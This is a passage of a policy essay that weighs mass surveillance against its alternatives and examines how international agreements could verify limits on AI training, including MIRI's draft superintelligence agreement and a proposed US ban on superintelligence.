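People who would abuse the surveillance system could come to control it even if its founders had good intentions. Brewer argues that if surveillance closed off other ways of doing harm, malicious people would seek jobs inside it. Governments would also have reason to widen its use, because banning one more act would take almost no extra resources. Even a government that used the system only against terrorism would pass it on to every later government.

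As a possible check on the officers, Bostrom suggests that the system could remove identifying details from a suspicious recording and show it to 100 randomly chosen citizens. The authorities would receive the full version only if at least ten voted for an investigation. If each citizen had a 5% chance of wrongly voting to investigate an innocent wearer, the group would report that wearer about 3% of the time. If each had a 20% chance of recognising a real threat, the group would catch it more than 99% of the time.

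This works well in theory, but the workload would be heavy. If each person triggered one five-minute review a month, everyone would have to spend more than eight hours a month watching other people's recordings. The calculation also assumes that the citizens make mistakes independently. If most of them distrusted a religious minority, a hundred votes would provide little more protection than one.

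Surveillance can do harm even when nobody abuses it. New and unpopular ideas often need privacy at first, and Brewer expects people who are always being recorded to think less freely and avoid seeming strange. Some evidence supports this. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism fell by roughly 20% to 30% after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. Similarly, a vaccine researcher who feared being mistaken for an attacker might choose a safer subject, which would slow the development of defences.

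In reply, Bostrom says that a society with less crime might have more trust and could do without harsh punishments. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny by forestalling a worse one begun in panic. Nielsen is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know about them. He asks whether designers could build "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it protected liberty while suppressing catastrophic risks. He is encouraged that existing systems have faults and that most have had little outside oversight or competition, because this leaves obvious improvements to try.

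The comparison with companies has limits. Nielsen himself notes that Apple has no power of life and death over him. Apple's customers can also switch to a rival, and courts can overrule it. A worldwide system of compulsory tags would have no rival, and its operators might control the courts.

A government could avoid some of these harms by waiting until a black ball appeared. Bostrom thinks that might be too late, because a blogger could turn a published result into simple instructions within days, while a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build. He therefore considers building the capacity in advance and leaving it mostly unused. But he accepts that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a later ruler could simply switch on. The case for building early is strongest when there would be very little warning, but then nobody could say in advance what the AI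 should look for.

### Alternatives to watching everyone

The table compares the freedom tag with four less intrusive approaches, both for the easy bomb and for a pathogen that an attacker can make only by ordering synthetic DNA.

| Approach | Easy bomb | Pathogen that needs ordered DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting people in risky jobs | almost useless, since no special job is needed | reduces the number of capable attackers |
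| Tracking materials and machines | fails, since everyone owns the parts | strong if every supplier takes part |
| Surveillance in both directions | neighbours might notice, but the method could spread | lets outsiders check suppliers, at a cost in secrecy |
| Revealing only the answer to an agreed question | limits abuse but does not improve detection | lets suppliers check orders without reading them |
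| Freedom tag | might work if assembly is slow and distinctive | adds little if suppliers already catch the order |

Bostrom recommends starting with partial measures, including background checks for staff in certain laboratories, licences for amateur biologists, better protection for whistleblowers and stricter checks on customers who buy biological supplies. Vetting works best in the first years of a dangerous technology, when only specialists with rare equipment can use it, and it could allow time to prepare more lasting measures. However, a determined person can evade the restrictions by moving to a country with laxer rules.

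Inspectors can track materials and machines without judging anyone's intentions or monitoring private conversations. For example, they can measure quantities of plutonium or check whether a DNA supplier screens its orders. But this protection lasts only while dangerous work depends on materials or suppliers that can be controlled, and benchtop synthesisers already let some laboratories bypass the DNA suppliers.

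The writer David Brin made a different proposal in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He expected cameras to spread regardless of the law, and described two future cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police can see the images. In the other, any citizen can look through any street camera and watch inside police headquarters, including the room where officers monitor the cameras. Brin preferred the second city because citizens could also watch the people in power.

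The security specialist Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that sharing information equally does not make people equal. A police officer who sees a citizen's identity card can arrest the citizen, but the citizen gains much less from seeing the officer's card. This is a serious objection to relying on openness between individuals, but it also supports opening government records to the public, which would narrow the difference in power. Brin's proposal has a further problem with the easy bomb, because a public recording of someone assembling it would teach the method to everyone who watched. With a DNA chokepoint, the public could instead inspect records of whether each supplier screened its orders, though these records could also show attackers which suppliers were careless.

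A more technical approach tries to separate useful information from everything that usually comes with it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) defines structured transparency as enforcing agreed rules about who can know what, when, and what they can do with it. A bomb-sniffing dog, for example, can indicate that a bag contains no explosives without revealing anything else about the contents.

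Three problems usually prevent such precision. Someone who receives a copy of the data can use it for other purposes. Information also comes in bundles, so a person who shows a driving licence to prove their age also reveals their name and address. And a trusted supervisor appointed to prevent misuse has the data too and could misuse it. Trask and colleagues think cryptography can greatly reduce the bundling and supervision problems but can never fully solve the copying problem.

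Their framework has five parts, which apply to a DNA order as follows. Input privacy means the screening service can check the sequence without reading it. Output privacy means nobody can reconstruct the rest of the order from the service's answer. Input verification proves that the order came from a particular laboratory, and output verification proves that the service ran the agreed test. Flow governance determines who may change the rules, for example by requiring several organisations to approve any addition to the list of dangerous sequences.

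Police work offers another example. In 2010 the FBI collected the numbers of some 150,000 phones that had been near several bank robberies, to find the few that had been near more than one. The computer scientists Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum later designed a way to compare encrypted lists so that investigators would learn only the numbers that appeared on all of them. Several independent agencies would have to cooperate to decrypt anything.

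Bostrom suggests applying similar methods to universal surveillance, so that it could operate only with permission from several independent parties. Suppose five organisations hold keys, any three can unlock a recording, and each has a 10% chance of becoming corrupt. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least three are corrupt is under 1%. If one government appoints all five, that probability is close to the 10% chance for a single organisation.

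Everyone can agree in advance to check whether a DNA order matches anything on the list, but there is no comparable test for whether someone is making the easy bomb. Encryption could hide innocent people's recordings from officers, but it could not help the AI distinguish a bomber from someone changing a battery, and an officer would still have to watch whatever the AI flagged. Trask and colleagues call their tools "morally agnostic". A government could use the same encryption to search every home for banned books and identify people to arrest, without learning anything else about its citizens.

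## From detection to enforcement between states

A state that catches another state breaking the rules can only argue, threaten, withhold trade or use force, whereas it could send the police after one of its own citizens. It often has to bargain even for the right to inspect. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were bargaining over that right. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*).

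Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. No expert had calculated the number of inspections that either side proposed. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. The two sides also disagreed about how inspectors would work and what the treaty would say. The treaty they signed in August left underground tests legal.

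Arithmetic could not have settled the dispute. Suppose seismographs recorded 50 ambiguous tremors a year in the Soviet Union, and inspectors chose among them at random. If one tremor was a secret test, three inspections would have a 6% chance of reaching it and seven would have a 14% chance. If ten were secret tests, the chances of reaching at least one would be 50% and 81%. Someone who feared a single test would have found both numbers hopeless. Someone who feared a long series, which a state normally needs to develop a new weapon, might have accepted either. (Real inspectors would have used other intelligence to choose, and could also have reached the right place and found nothing.)

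Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to show how politicians used uncertainty about detection. A state could muffle an underground explosion to some extent, but nobody knew how well this would work in practice. Opponents of a test ban assumed that muffling would be easy and called any remaining risk unacceptable. Supporters stressed how difficult it would be and the consequences of getting caught. Both sides made technical claims, but the science did not determine how much risk to accept.

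### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Rival states seldom agree to limit arms, even though arms races are expensive and often leave neither side stronger than before. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, which more monitoring should reduce. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring also creates a danger. A state that lets inspectors confirm there are no banned missiles at its bases has to reveal where the bases are, and a rival could later use that information to choose targets.

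Their model predicts an agreement only if some level of openness would reveal cheating without endangering the state that opens up. More openness is needed when a hidden violation could do more damage, and less is safe when inspectors would pass other secret work on their way to the weapons.

A simplified example shows how the two limits interact. Suppose an arms race costs a state $10 billion a year, and inspectors must visit 15 sites for a fair chance of catching a violation. If each visit exposes secrets worth $1 billion, the agreement costs $15 billion to save $10 billion, and the state refuses. If satellites already show everything important at nine sites, only six visits expose anything new, and the state gains $4 billion by signing. Real secrets have no such price, but the same tradeoff explains why the superpowers could limit missile silos in the 1970s, when satellites could count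 them without anyone's permission.

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on the great powers between the world wars, the superpowers in the Cold War, and Iraq after 1991. By their count, these cases cover almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for obstructing weapons inspectors, and their targets included the organisations that protected Saddam Hussein. Weeks later, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspectors' work to eavesdrop on those organisations. Saddam had also hidden weapons for years, so fear of spying was probably not his only reason to obstruct the inspectors.

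Biology is a hard case in this model because legal and illegal work use the same equipment. Daley, drawing on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, adds that the plant around a fermenter may contain many legitimate trade secrets. AI computing falls in between. A large cluster is visible from outside, but the same chips may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. An inspector who checks how heavily the chips are used could also learn how much computing a state could mobilise in a crisis.

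### Monitoring tools that are also spying tools

Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, examines how new technology changes this trade-off. Tools that work from outside a country make agreements easier, because a rival would use them with or without an agreement. Tools that need the host country's permission help only if the host can confirm what they collected, which Vaynman calls demonstrable control. Technology that helps states hide violations makes agreements harder, because other states then demand more access.

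A human inspector offers only partial control. The host can fix the inspector's route and schedule, and even confiscate the notes, but it can't choose which way the inspector looks or find out what the inspector remembers. A mounted camera with an agreed view and resolution is safer for the host. Old equipment can therefore be better than new, because both sides know what it can do. Vaynman applies these tests to four technologies:

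| Technology | Effect on watching from outside | Can the host confirm what the monitor collected? | Expected effect on agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small satellites | much better | seldom matters, since they need no permission | more likely |
| Drones | better, but the target may shoot them down | hard, because a drone can change course | more likely if used from outside, less likely if the host has to admit them |
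| 3D printing | mixed, since states could rebuild weapons quickly but networked printers are open to spies | easier, because the designs are digital | mixed |
| AI analysis | faster, but with unpredictable errors | very hard | less likely |

A government that discovers a violation with a secret satellite may not want to publish the image, because doing so would show rivals what the satellite can see. It can publish a commercial satellite image instead, if the company that took it is still allowed to sell it.

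AI analysis is the worst case in Vaynman's scheme because hosts can no longer tell which information is harmless. A detail that means nothing to a human inspector may reveal a weakness when software combines it with thousands of others. The monitoring state could reassure the host by explaining how its software works, but it usually treats that as secret too. Image software has improved greatly since 2021, which makes it better at detecting violations and more worrying to hosts.

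Daley develops this concern for an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each would declare its large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, with no limit on the size of the runs. Besides showing compliance, records of chip use could show how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and failures could show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could combine the records with data on electricity use, hiring and publications. It could also keep them for years and analyse them again with better AI, so a cautious country would have to consider what future software might find before allowing monitoring.

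Daley expects a vicious circle in which a host that fears spying provides less data, leaving more doubt about whether it is complying. Politicians who dislike the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which make the host more afraid of spying. Better AI speeds this up on both sides, so a more capable monitor may make an agreement less likely.

This mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far because no such agreement exists. The nuclear record is mixed. The circle resembles what happened in 1963, but in 1987 the same two states accepted far more intrusive inspections than either had proposed in 1963. Vaynman's own scheme also offers a possible partial solution. If AI can extract more from satellite images and public records, monitors may need less access to the inside of a data centre.

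### Revealing less

Negotiators have sometimes managed to limit what inspectors learn. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe how the INF Treaty of 1987 did this. For thirteen years, inspectors could stand at the gates of former missile factories but could not enter. They could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and in some cases X-ray it.

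A *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, can further limit what inspectors learn. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston designed one that lets inspectors confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead without learning how it is built. The inspectors send neutrons through the object onto a grid of detectors. This would normally produce a picture that reveals details of the design, so the owner first loads each detector with a secret count. If a real warhead would add 300 counts at one detector and 450 at another, the owner loads them with 700 and 550. Every detector then ends at about 1,000, and the inspectors see a blank picture. A fake with different contents would leave some detectors above or below that total.

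The owner could try to load the detectors to suit a fake, so it has to prepare two sets, and the inspectors decide at random which set goes behind the suspect object and which behind a warhead they know to be real. A cheating owner has a one in two chance of escaping each round, and less than a one in a thousand chance of escaping ten. The inspectors still need to start with a warhead they trust, perhaps one they have picked from a deployed missile.

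Something similar might work for AI. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by American, Chinese and other authors, examines how governments could turn broad aims into concrete claims that others can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and notes that the methods vary in maturity. It also considers how the two countries could develop tools that both trust. A narrow claim reveals less than a broad one, because checking "no run at this site exceeded 10²⁵ operations" requires only a yes or a no, while checking "this site is used responsibly" gives inspectors a reason to look at everything.

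Even yes-or-no answers reveal something if inspectors ask often enough. If a site reported every day whether a large run was under way, its rivals would learn when each run began and ended. Reporting every three months would hide those dates, but an 80-day run could start and finish between two reports. Daley wants designers to measure such leaks before anyone signs an agreement, and to let the host check what the monitors kept. Researchers have shown how to reduce leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole agreement against a determined state.

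### What follows detection

In 1961, when negotiators were preoccupied with instruments and inspectors, the strategist Fred Iklé argued in his *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?" that detection deters violations only if an effective response is likely to follow. A potential violator also considers what the other side will do with the evidence. The violator can dispute the facts or offer excuses, and it can count on a democratic public's reluctance to pay for a new arms race.

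Germany's rearmament is an extreme example, because detecting it took no effort. In March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany had an air force and would reintroduce conscription, both of which the Treaty of Versailles forbade. Three months later, Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a fleet 35% as large as Britain's, far above the Versailles limits. The INF Treaty failed more slowly. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. By the time the United States left the treaty in 2019, Russia had deployed the missile.

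A little arithmetic shows how much the response matters. Suppose a violator keeps its whole gain unless the others both detect the violation and respond effectively, in which case it suffers a loss. The chance of detection needed to deter it is then

chance of detection needed = gain ÷ ((gain + loss) × chance of an effective response)

If a state would gain as much from a violation as it would lose from the response, and a response to detection is certain, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If only half of detections lead to an effective response, monitors would have to catch every violation. If only a quarter do, even perfect monitoring would not deter the state. If half of detections lead to a response but the loss is three times the gain, the required chance of detection returns to 50%. A government may therefore achieve more by making its threats believable than by buying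 sensors.

This is a particular problem for AI, because ordinary sanctions would hardly deter a state that expects superintelligence to give it lasting dominance. Daley adds that a state that expects its own lead to be decisive would have little reason to accept monitoring at all.

### Timely warning

The response also has to come soon enough. Under the standard of *timely warning*, monitors must detect a violation while the other states still have time to stop it:

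time to detect + time to confirm + time to decide and act < time the violator needs

Panda and McKeon describe timely detection as the core of the IAEA's work. To see what it would require for AI, suppose a state secretly starts a training run that will take 120 days, and a foreign intelligence agency notices the site after 30. The times in the table are guesses, except for two deadlines from Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, which gives an accused state five days to explain itself and gives inspectors access within 24 hours of a decision to inspect.

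| Step | Days needed | Day of the run when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| An agency notices the site | 30 | 30 |
| The accused state gives its explanation | 5 | 35 |
| Governments agree to inspect | 14 | 49 |
| Inspectors get access | 1 | 50 |
| Inspectors confirm the violation | 7 | 57 |
| Governments agree on a response and stop the run | 21 | 78 |

The response succeeds with 42 days to spare, when the run is 65% complete. The steps after detection take 48 days, so an agency that noticed the site after day 72 would be too late. If monitors have a 20% chance of finding the site in any 30-day period, they have a 59% chance of finding it before the run ends but a 41% chance of finding it by day 72.

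If the model in the example instead became dangerous halfway through the run, monitors would have to notice the site by day 12, and their chance of doing so would be under 9%. But if building the site took a year and was itself a violation, they would have twelve more months to look, and their chance of finding it in time would be 96%. An agreement that bans undeclared clusters therefore provides much more warning than one that bans only large training runs.

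The response must also physically stop the work. Cutting off the electricity could do so in minutes, while trade sanctions might take years to work. Even after a power cut, a violator with a second cluster could resume the run there from a saved checkpoint. According to Daley, a system that detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

### The draft superintelligence agreement

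Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California published their draft agreement in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Superintelligence here means AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

The proposal by Scher and colleagues forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ in advance and check that the code uses only methods from an approved list. Smaller runs are unrestricted. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about three times the upper limit. Scher and colleagues chose computation as their measure because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

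Every group of connected chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move into a declared facility within 120 days. States would update their chip registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A new technical body would continuously check the chips at declared sites using inspectors, cameras, power measurements and the other layers of chip monitoring. If it could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the facility.

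The limit of 16 chips is meant to leave time for a response. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of this size would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The weak point is larger, undeclared clusters. A hidden group of 1,000 chips, too small for satellites to find reliably, could pass 10²⁴ in about two weeks, faster than states could respond under the procedure in the table.

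The draft sets the limit well below the level its authors consider dangerous, so passing it would not itself be a catastrophe. If the danger began at 10²⁷ operations, those 1,000 chips would need decades to reach it. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a thousandfold margin would disappear in a little over six years.

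For this reason the draft also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep in touch with. They concede that a handful of people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to notice.

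A state that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection, and each country would have to accept up to 20 a year, nearly three times what Washington asked for in 1963. However, the governing council has to approve each one by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so as written, either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The inspections are also modeled on a procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention that no member used in the treaty's first 25 years, which gives further reason for doubt.

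Each of the two powers would therefore rely on its own intelligence agencies, and the draft encourages this. It also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment. That member would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop once the threat had ended, and the council would review the attack afterwards. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack.

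States that stayed out would get no AI chips or chipmaking machines from members, and their neighbours could use force against them on the same terms. Joining would let them keep and use AI chips under supervision. This might well persuade small and medium-sized countries to join. The threat of force is much less believable against China or the United States, since bombing a data centre in either could start a nuclear war. Scher and colleagues point to attacks on Iraq and Iran as precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons.

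### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

An American bill would start with national law. A press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, announced the bill on 3 September 2026, and Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the text on 23 September. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that it would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. The bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

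A domestic regulator avoids much of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. American companies may worry about leaks to competitors, but admitting an American official does not expose their country to a foreign army. The government can also use courts and police. The hard part is defining what to ban. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

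A rule based on a model's abilities targets the danger more directly than one based on a count of operations. But officials can measure abilities only by testing a model that someone has already trained, so prevention would have to depend mostly on the pause on development.

The bill would direct the American government to seek international agreements but would give it no means of enforcing a ban abroad. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Supporters can reply that the United States could hardly ask other countries to accept a ban it had not adopted.

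The table sets both proposals beside Daley's more modest agreement:

| | Daley's warning agreement | Draft superintelligence agreement | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What monitors check | large training runs and stocks of chips | chips, training runs and some research | advanced AI systems |
| Who checks | a jointly governed secretariat | a technical body and national intelligence agencies | a new federal department |
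| What violators face | more inspections or loss of market access | sanctions, loss of chips, and force as a last resort | penalties that include prison |
| States outside | needs help from other states that host chips | no chips or chipmaking machines, and possible force | diplomacy |

### Whether states could make it work

Scher and colleagues believe their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it at once. They rely on the small number of chip suppliers, and point out that continuous monitoring is routine in other industries. The IAEA, for example, uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. They admit that governments lack the political will to adopt the agreement, and that further AI progress could make it less effective.

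NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, rejects arms control for AI. Arms control counts and caps weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology that states compete to build across their whole economies. In its view, arms control has no way to limit computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. The objection is strong against caps on a country's overall AI strength but weaker against limits on particular training runs, because IAEA inspectors already monitor a civilian nuclear industry whose materials could be used to make bombs. But AI is worth far more to most economies than nuclear power, so governments would give up more by accepting limits.

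Panda and McKeon point out that people who borrow from nuclear history often mix up two kinds of verification. The IAEA checks that civilian programmes stay civilian, while arms control treaties let rival powers check each other's weapons. The draft agreement needs both, and the checks between rivals are harder because the accused state may be too powerful to punish.

Technical work can still help prepare for agreements between states. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that negotiators later used in the 1996 nuclear test ban. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed for years about how to measure the explosions. In 1988 each side's scientists measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty came into force two years later. Daley thinks such a process would take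 too long for AI and suggests short, repeated trials by laboratories, chipmakers and government agencies.

Panda and McKeon also warn against designing verification around the worst case. The more dangerous a technology seems, the harder governments find it to ignore unlikely scenarios, and uncertainty about a rival can lead them to make costly plans of their own. Scher and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that nobody anywhere can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. If they are right, any gap in monitoring looks intolerable, and opponents of an agreement will always be able to find one.

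An imperfect agreement is more fairly compared with no agreement, since that is usually the alternative. Suppose that under an agreement some state makes a serious secret attempt with a probability of 5% a year, and the others stop nine attempts in ten. Over 20 years, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If each success carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, whether secret or open, the total risk would be around 1% under the agreement, compared with 10% if everyone raced openly. People working in secret might be more reckless, because they could not ask outsiders to check their work. Even if a secret success carried a 50% risk, the total under the agreement would be about 5%.
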